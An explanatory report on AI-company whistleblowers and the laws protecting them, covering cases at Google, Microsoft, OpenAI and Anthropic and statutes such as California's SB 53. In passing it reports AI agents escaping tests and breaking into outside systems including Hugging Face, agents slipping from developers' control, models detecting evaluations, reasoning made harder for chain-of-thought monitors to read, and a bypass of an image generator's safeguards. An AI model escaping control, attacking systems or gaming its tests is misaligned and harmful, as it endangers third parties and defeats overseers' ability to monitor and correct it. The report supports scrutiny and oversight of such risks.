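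More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest over Timnit Gebru's departure. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that it had led some staff to question their place at the company, and he promised a review. In February 2021 Google changed how it handled departures and research approvals. The same day it fired Margaret Mitchell, the other leader of Gebru's team, saying she had copied confidential files out of the company.

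Gebru's case is borderline whistleblowing, because the paper drew mostly on published research, though outsiders could not have known that Google had tried to stop it. That attempt probably brought the paper many more readers. AIWI fairly credits Gebru with internal policy and structural changes, but these concerned the treatment of staff and papers, and Google went on building larger language models.

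### Shane Jones at Microsoft

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator in his spare time. In December 2023 he reported a way to bypass the safeguards of the OpenAI model behind it. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. He says Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he did.

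He then wrote to members of Congress and, in March 2024, to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He said the generator produced violent and sexual images even when the user had not asked for them. OpenAI said the technique he first reported did not get past its safety systems. Microsoft said it had internal channels for such concerns and appreciated his testing.

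Within days of the March letters, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts Jones had complained about, although journalists found that others still produced disturbing images. The disclosure fairly clearly led to the change, because Microsoft blocked the particular words that Jones and the press had named. Anyone could type those words and see the result, so the company could not easily dismiss him as mistaken. AIWI lists him as still working at Microsoft.

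### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which was looking for ways to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking information. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an interview in which Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that the company needed to protect its models and research secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. He said he shared the memo with the board after a serious security incident, and that HR gave him an official warning for doing so.

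The alleged leak was a document of safety ideas that he had sent about six months earlier to three outside researchers for comment. He calls it harmless. He also says OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI says the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal, and that it had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before he joined.

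The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messages early in 2023. The report supports his claim that there was reason to worry, but it cannot show which of the two documents led OpenAI to fire him. He later started an investment fund that soon managed more than a billion dollars, so the dismissal did no lasting harm to his career.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI the same month, having lost confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems became more capable. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also barred them from revealing that it existed. Staff who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's wealth.

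The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing the clause, some with his signature. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company had also released most former employees from the agreements by then.

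This is the best evidence that a disclosure changed what an AI company did. OpenAI had used the agreements for years but dropped them within days of the documents appearing, before any regulator had intervened. Kokotajlo's refusal alone would probably not have been enough, since he had been refusing for weeks before the first article. The unnamed people who supplied the documents made it hard for the company to treat the clause as a drafting mistake.

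In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI insiders had filed a complaint with the SEC alleging that the company's contracts made staff give up whistleblower rewards and ask permission before talking to regulators. The SEC had fined other companies for similar terms. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

### From the "Right to Warn" letter to Californian law

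On 4 June 2024, thirteen people, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws mostly concern illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

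1. Stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
2. Set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Allow staff to criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. It had also announced a new Safety and Security Committee the week before, though VentureBeat noted that many of the committee's members already sat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI had largely met the first demand before the letter appeared. The fourth demand would have required a company to let employees disclose its secrets if they judged that the other routes had failed. No leading developer agreed to it at the time.

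The letter had more influence on legislators. AIWI credits Kokotajlo's campaign with a significant influence on California's SB 53. The state's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and then asked a group of academics for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, made the same point as the letter, that dangerous conduct such as breaking a company's own safety policy may be legal. They suggested that whistleblower protection could cover more than illegal acts. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which protects some AI staff who report catastrophic dangers.

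But SB 1047 already had clauses protecting whistleblowers when the state senate passed it in May 2024, two weeks before the letter, and its author, Scott Wiener, also wrote SB 53, so California did not get the idea from the letter. The letter did give legislators a clear argument for protecting people who report dangers that break no law, as well as witnesses who had worked inside the companies. The exit contracts gave them a concrete example of the problem. California might well have passed some protection without the letter, though probably with less attention to such dangers.

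SB 53 also protects less than the signatories wanted. It covers reports to government officials and to managers with authority over the problem, but not disclosures of confidential information to the press.

### Departures and disputes from 2024 to early 2026

Other OpenAI staff left and explained why. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

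Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for such systems, left that October with a similar complaint about limits on his research, but he criticized the company much less harshly. He wrote that AI developers in general did not automatically give safety enough attention, and Fortune (2024) noted that he had thanked Altman for comments on a draft. He expected to be more persuasive from outside, because people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype.

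In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees and outside experts sent a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #53*). OpenAI announced in May that its non-profit parent would keep control, and the attorneys general allowed a modified plan in October. The letter added to existing pressure, since the attorneys general had already been examining the plan and Elon Musk was already suing to stop it. But unlike most open letters, it was addressed to officials who had the power to block the plan.

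Two disputes from 2026 are harder to assess. In January, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president responsible for product policy. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, she had opposed a planned mode that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and doubted that the company could keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

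Disagreement over a product feature is ordinary internal dissent, so Beiermeister's case counts as retaliation for whistleblowing only if OpenAI dismissed her because of her warnings about children. The timing is equally consistent with that explanation and with OpenAI's. Devin Kim sued xAI, Musk's AI company, the same year.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon worked as a researcher for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. He also wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill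 everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months. Its employees earn no equity until they have stayed for six months, so he left with none, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which answers those who see warnings about powerful AI as advertising. He still held equity in OpenAI, which would lose value if the public and legislators acted on his warning.

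His sacrifice is evidence that he was sincere, but it does not show that he was right. He revealed no particular wrongdoing, and told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners, and thought that what he called "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was helping staff justify continuing. He also said that models now routinely detect when somebody is testing them, which makes the tests less informative.

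Axios and others called Coxon a whistleblower, but he is better described as someone who resigned publicly over an opinion, because his posts contained no incident for a regulator to investigate. He could report his colleagues' private beliefs, which outsiders could not easily check, but industry leaders had said similar things in public.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". New York City Council speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify on 5 October as the council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

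### Separating Coxon's effect from the agent breaches

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development, and AI companies made pledges within days. It is unclear how much Coxon contributed to either, since the companies were already under pressure because AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had been breaking into other organisations' computers.

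| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose, about a week apart, that their models escaped from tests and broke into outside systems |
| Late August | METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports on the OpenAI breach |
| Early September | News reports say that OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site and that the company had known for months |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
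| September | Amodei publishes his essay and the companies make their pledges |
| 23 September | News reports describe more OpenAI breaches, including one of an Australian government website |
| 1 October | News breaks that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers; California issues a subpoena to the company over its agents |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The most serious of these breaches was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked it over about two and a half days in July. An AFP report published by BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), traced Silicon Valley's debate about slowing down to that incident. Both companies had paused some of their tests in the summer, well before Coxon resigned.

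Anthropic also said in September that it would let outside evaluators such as METR check its safety practices. OpenAI had already brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, so this idea was not new either. Executives seldom draft an essay or negotiate a pledge in a few days, so they may have started work before they heard of Coxon.

He may still have affected the timing and tone. His resignation reached 100 million people, which made silence more awkward for Amodei and gave journalists a person to put at the centre of a technical story. A message or draft showing that Anthropic brought its announcement forward because of him would be good evidence that he had an effect. Without one, the breaches are the better explanation, since they came first and had already changed what both companies were doing.

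### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Wang was a programme manager. In 2025 the three had co-written, with others, a paper on monitoring AI models by reading their "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A monitor can sometimes catch a model planning something harmful there. They and their co-authors warned that the method was imperfect and that developers could easily lose it.

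On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a design that improved performance but made its reasoning harder to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Security staff called three safety researchers into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relayed *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

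Some of the three fired researchers had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. Mercer (2026) noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* that OpenAI regarded the messaging app Signal as unapproved but said using it was not the only reason they were fired.

The three gave different accounts of why they were fired. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls over 'abrupt' firing of OpenAI safety team members*, reported that OpenAI told Korbak in a meeting, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni wrote that the company had fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

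Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they didn't. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so the company was writing the rules as it went along. They also said that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors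 could see.

OpenAI said the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. It called this a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had disclosed. It denied ever firing anybody for raising concerns, and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. But the company did not tell reporters which rules the researchers had broken or what information they had mishandled.

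The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI may have wanted Korbak to talk to METR and still have objected to particular messages or files. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he communicated. That would fit a genuine breach of procedure, but it would also fit a company looking for a respectable reason to remove a critic. All three had posted about safety in September, in some cases calling on AI companies to slow down.

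Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because OpenAI should have records of her request to the IT department and her message to the executive. Companies often keep such records private for ordinary reasons, so OpenAI's silence proves little. But if the Signal messages have disappeared, both OpenAI and the researchers may be unable to show whether they contained secrets.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that the dismissed researchers probably would not qualify as whistleblowers in law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that California's whistleblower protection does not cover employees who share information with private groups. He said that it probably should not, and that he could not judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers had shared.

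They may not be whistleblowers in the ordinary sense either, because they do not claim to have exposed hidden wrongdoing. They say the company punished them for doing their jobs, which involved dealing with outsiders. If they are right, the damage could be greater than in a typical whistleblower case, because evaluators depend on employees who feel free to answer their questions.

The three said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Outsiders would find this hard to confirm, since frightened employees are unlikely to say so publicly. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It may have been negotiating those contracts before the letter, so they are weak evidence that the letter worked.

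### Inquiries and lawsuits after the dismissals

The three are not known to have sued OpenAI or settled with it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said the company seemed to be firing whistleblowers and that he would demand an explanation. Other officials were more concerned with the agents. The FTC had opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI the same day the dismissals became public.

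California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages. California still has to prove these claims in court.

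A few days earlier, four non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists incidents including a false tip to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library.

Employees' visible role in these cases was small. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI staff who warned of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, but he does so to explain why the matter is urgent. His evidence of what went wrong is mainly the incidents themselves. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, and outside researchers exposed the takeover of the German wiki. Outsiders could find the harm because it occurred outside the company, as with Volkswagen's diesel cars. Unnamed employees may have helped reporters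 with the later stories, but nobody can credit them without knowing who they were.

Insiders may matter more as the case goes on. Only they would know about an agent that escaped and harmed nobody outside the company, or a warning that a manager ignored. Bonta's complaint that OpenAI has withheld details of its incidents suggests that such a witness could help him.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's 22 cases

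The largest collection of such cases comes from AIWI, which found more than 70 at AI and technology companies and had published 22 by March 2026. Six are about named people: Gebru, Jones, Kokotajlo, Frances Haugen, Jack Poulson and Lukasz Krupski. The other 16 are anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026, including six about OpenAI and five about xAI.

Many of the anonymous disclosures concerned shrinking safety work. Sources said OpenAI had cut the time for testing its main models from months to days, and that xAI had only two or three safety staff for most of 2025. Others concerned children, including one about an internal Meta policy that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with them. After Reuters asked about the document in August 2025, Meta confirmed it was real and removed the passages.

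Insiders also said that OpenAI had built a tool to find leakers, which used internal messages and email to work out which employees had seen leaked information. Several months later, the company's security staff asked Korbak and his colleagues to unlock their phones.

The number of known cases at each company is a poor guide to which company is most dangerous. OpenAI's products are famous and reporters follow the company closely, so someone who leaks from it can easily find a journalist. A company with six known disclosures may have worse problems than a company with none, or its staff may just be more willing to speak out.

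AIWI found that all six named cases had some impact on the company, but this is weak evidence because AIWI counted public scrutiny as impact. Any whistleblower well known enough for a case study has attracted public scrutiny, so a result below 100% was hardly possible. The collection could not have included a researcher who quit after her manager ignored her warning and told no one else about it.

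Six cases would be too few to estimate how often disclosures have an impact, even if they had been chosen at random. If only 60% of disclosures had an impact, all six cases in a random sample would have had one about 5% of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). This sample was not random, so the true rate could be much lower. AIWI also invited the whistleblowers, but not the companies, to review the case studies, and this may have made the effects look larger.

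The six cases look less uniform under a stricter test: whether the company changed the specific thing the person complained about. OpenAI dropped its exit contracts and Microsoft blocked some prompts. Google ended its Chinese search engine and Tesla recalled its cars, but both had other strong reasons. Google kept developing the kind of model Gebru criticised, and Haugen's effect on Facebook's products is hard to separate from that of the attorneys general. The collection is still useful as a record of what insiders have alleged and how companies responded, but not as an estimate of an employee's chances.

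### Hidden facts and public warnings

The AI cases fall roughly into two groups. Some people revealed a fact that their company had kept from the public or not acknowledged, such as a contract clause, a chatbot policy or a fault in an image generator. Others, such as Coxon and Brundage, gave an opinion about where the industry was heading, which readers could accept or reject depending on how much they trusted the speaker. The "Right to Warn" letter mostly belongs in the second group, though several signatories had first-hand experience of the contracts they described.

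Disclosures of hidden facts brought quicker and more specific changes than warnings based on opinion. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta each changed the contract, prompts or policy in question within days or weeks. In all three cases, people could check the claim using either a document the company could not deny or a test anyone could repeat. Warnings based on opinion have mainly brought attention, hearings and support for laws that take a year or more to pass.

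This does not mean a fact is always the better choice. A company can delete a clause in an afternoon, but Coxon was asking the whole industry to change course, which no single company could bring about even if it agreed with him. The companies also gave up little in the cases that succeeded quickly. Nobody has yet shown that a disclosure by an AI employee made a developer cancel or delay a major model.

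The personal consequences differ too. Brundage and Coxon chose when to leave and disclosed no confidential documents, and neither is known to have been sued by his former employer. Coxon's main known loss was the equity he would have earned by staying two more months. Kokotajlo risked much more, but only because of a contract that OpenAI has since abandoned.

OpenAI dismissed four employees over internal material that they had shared, or were suspected of sharing, with outside researchers: Aschenbrenner in 2024, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni in 2026. It also accused Wang of misusing her access to email. All four dispute the company's account. Jones reported a fault to regulators and kept his job, perhaps because he had told Microsoft first and his evidence came from a product that the public could test. The anonymous sources of the Meta and exit contract documents are not known to have lost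 their jobs, but they were safe only as long as their companies did not identify them.

An employee with a general worry can therefore predict fairly well what they would lose by resigning and saying why. An employee with evidence of a specific danger is more likely to get it fixed but takes a greater risk, especially if the evidence is confidential and they give it to a private safety group with no official standing.

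## Laws and company policies covering AI staff

An employee of an AI company who reports a danger to a government official has more legal protection than one who tells a private safety group. How much more depends on where the employee works. California has a whistleblower law written for AI companies, Illinois will have one from January 2027, and Congress is still considering a federal one. Elsewhere, employees rely on general whistleblower laws and their employer's promises.

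### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies seldom publish how many calculations their training uses. In January the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, though others had probably passed the threshold.

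Any employee of these companies can still report a breach of the law. SB 53 makes this right more useful by creating new legal duties. A large developer (with more than $500 million in annual revenue) now breaks the law if it misleads the public about catastrophic risks, fails to report a serious incident to the state or ignores its own published safety framework.

Far fewer people can report a danger that breaks no law. The law reserves this for "covered employees", and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI expects most staff whose work relates to AI safety to qualify, but a court could limit the term to the few who deal with catastrophic risks. Outside evaluators do not qualify, and neither do contractors, although developers often hire them to look for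 weaknesses in models.

The danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes a billion-dollar cyberattack directed by a person, and hundreds of deaths in separate accidents.

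Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists, but even that can be hard to judge. Suppose an engineer sees a 1% chance of a billion-dollar accident. The law does not specify whether 1% is a "material" risk, and the engineer has to decide before knowing how a court would rule.

According to the text of the law on FindLaw, covered employees can take these concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on each report and inform directors every quarter, except any director accused in the report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. It also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but if the company identifies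 them, the ban on retaliation applies only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, with the same favourable burden of proof as under Sarbanes-Oxley, and recover legal fees after winning. A judge can also intervene early, for example by ordering the company to keep the employee on while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten colleagues into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Since contested cases can take years, an early order may help more than compensation at the end.

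The state penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, but the workplace safety studies suggest that weak penalties do little to change employers' behaviour. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticised SB 53 for setting no proper time limit or remedies of its own, leaving employees to rely on the general labour code.

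### How SB 53 became narrower

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or officer. The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, so that only covered employees were protected when they reported dangers that broke no law. The experts Governor Newsom consulted had recommended protecting all staff, contractors and third parties.

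It is unclear who asked for the change. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details, and the state senate withheld any records of direct contact with his office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers could do to the companies' reputations and trade secrets. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and said Anthropic had given technical assistance.

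SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred yet. The newspaper fairly criticizes the law's limits on who can report, but it goes too far in claiming that the law protects most warnings only after somebody has been hurt. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but that list mainly determines which employees are covered.

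The article also wrongly describes a clause about falling share prices as a limit on what whistleblowers can recover. The clause excludes a fall in the value of equity from property damage, so a stock market loss cannot by itself make a risk catastrophic under SB 53. However, the law does not mention companies that threaten to take back a departing employee's equity, as OpenAI did.

Although the drafts became narrower in other ways, legislators broadened them by halving the number of people who had to be at risk. An early version required a risk to more than 100 people, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

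### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An early draft banned retaliation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The final text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word but has no whistleblower section, leaving the rights of staff to existing law.

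New York's existing whistleblower law is broader than SB 53 in most respects. Section 740 of the state's labour code, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers employees, former employees and individual contractors in every industry. They can report, or refuse to take part in, anything they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if it breaks no law and threatens only a few people.

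Unlike California's law, New York's requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem before they go to a public body. There are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. Employees have two years to sue over retaliation and can win reinstatement, lost pay and, in the worst cases, punitive damages. But a judge can order an employee who brings a baseless case to pay the employer's legal fees.

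The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's whistleblower section nearly word for word, including the limit to covered employees. It adds the state's emergency management agency to those they can report to. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, a year before large developers must publish safety frameworks and hire auditors.

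Illinois legislators left California's rules on burden of proof, legal fees and court orders out of SB 315. The bill also creates no right to sue and does not list retaliation among the offences that carry a civil penalty. An employee who loses a job would therefore probably have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which already covers substantial and specific dangers.

SB 315 also adds a sentence to the general act to protect employees who disclose a breach of the new AI law. The act's main clauses specify who must receive a report, but the added sentence does not. Read literally, it could protect an employee who tells a journalist, which SB 53 does not do. No court has ruled on it yet, and a judge might decide that the legislators did not intend such broad protection.

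### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would give AI staff the same minimum protection in every state. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the responsible committee's chairman in support of the bill.

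The U.S. Senate bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a security weakness that might let somebody steal an advanced model. It would also protect those who report a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover reports to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress, but not to the press.

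For decades, federal law has protected federal employees who report such dangers. In 2010 an appeals court applied the standard to the case of Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who had told the *Washington Post* that reduced patrols were making a busy road more dangerous. The judges considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A danger can qualify without threatening dozens of lives, but it must be more than a vague or remote fear.

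A whistleblower who won under the bill would get reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An engineer earning $300,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would lose $450,000 in pay and receive $900,000 before interest. The bill does not mention equity, so a court would have to decide whether unvested shares count. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or force a dispute into arbitration.

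Employees would first complain to the Labor Department, following the procedure in the aviation law that John Barnett used against Boeing. Unlike Barnett, they could move to federal court and ask for a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years to start that lawsuit, but under the aviation procedure employees have only 90 days to file the first complaint. Someone who relied on the longer limit could miss the shorter one and lose the case, the way Paul Somers lost his protection under Sarbanes-Oxley.

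In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. They prefer the proposal to SB 53 for its lower threshold, though Koch has an interest as the founder of AIWI, which campaigns for such laws. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

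None of these proposals had become law by early December. Congress was still working on the defence bill, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to use it for stricter controls on chip exports. If the final version leaves out the amendment, Grassley's own bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

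The state laws may not last either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI regulations in court, according to the San Francisco Public Press. New York's general whistleblower law applies to every industry, so it is probably a less likely target than SB 53.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends the existing Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. This protection began on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission's AI Office had opened a secure online channel for reports in November 2025. For about eight months, people could use the channel without being sure that the directive would protect them.

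The directive does not protect reports of dangers that break no EU law. Since August 2025, however, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", secure their models and report serious incidents. A company that knows about a grave danger and does nothing may therefore be breaking the law. The directive also protects reports of breaches that are very likely to happen and of conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules.

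This mainly helps staff who work in the EU. Most employees of the leading developers are in California, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive. Its own 1998 law protects workers who report that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit contracts. Transformer's late-2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* described the policy as quite general, with little detail about how the company would protect people who used it. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also defend the company if the employee later sued. OpenAI had not promised to publish how many reports it received or what it did about them.

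When the article appeared, Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. In its October 2024 safety policy, it had already promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of that policy, and that non-disparagement agreements would not stop them from raising safety concerns in public or revealing that the agreements existed. The second promise goes further than any of the American laws, which do not clearly protect public statements about dangers that break no law.

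Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation, and Google's code covers Google DeepMind staff. Neither company had published a policy for AI concerns, and neither answered Transformer's questions about whether it would. xAI had not published a comparable policy either. After AIWI campaigned for better reporting channels among staff at one AI company, which it did not name, the company sent AIWI a legal demand to stop.

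OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI has signed its safety chapter. That chapter describes a healthy safety culture as one where the company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who reports systemic risks to the authorities. Meta refused to sign the code.

An employee who has lost a job may find these promises hard to enforce, because a policy does not normally change an American company's right to dismiss staff without giving a reason. SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, so the voluntary policies matter most for people the law leaves out, such as contractors and staff in other states.

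### Trade secrets and manageability

AI companies have good reasons to worry about broad whistleblower protection. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can fit on a few storage drives and may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. The Institute for Law & AI argues that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's employees. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help somebody copy it.

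But these are mainly arguments for limiting whom employees can tell. A contractor who describes a danger to the attorney general in confidence exposes no more than a safety engineer who does the same. Restricting protection to safety staff therefore does little to protect trade secrets unless the government cannot keep them confidential. Illinois and the California Legislature's *SB 53* both address that concern by exempting covered employees' reports from state freedom of information laws.

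A stronger argument for a narrow law is that it would be easier to manage. Safety researchers constantly disagree with their managers, often about risks nobody can measure. If every such disagreement could become a protected disclosure, a company might hesitate to dismiss a poor performer who had once objected to a launch. Gandhi worried that many more people would use broad protection unfairly. Under the federal bill, judges might also have to decide whether a company's response to a technical risk was "appropriate", which few of them could do without help.

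New York's law handles this problem better than SB 53 does. It protects many more people, but usually requires them to tell the company first and allows some penalty for baseless lawsuits. Telling the company first gives managers a chance to fix the reported problem or explain why it is less serious than it looks. But the company also learns who is worried before any regulator does.

Companies may also gain from broader protection. Anthropic supported the vetoed SB 1047 but criticised its whistleblower clauses. It later backed SB 53 and chose to publish its own policy. Koch argues that good internal channels let managers catch problems before they become scandals, and the hotline data from public companies are consistent with this.

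### An engineer who warns a regulator

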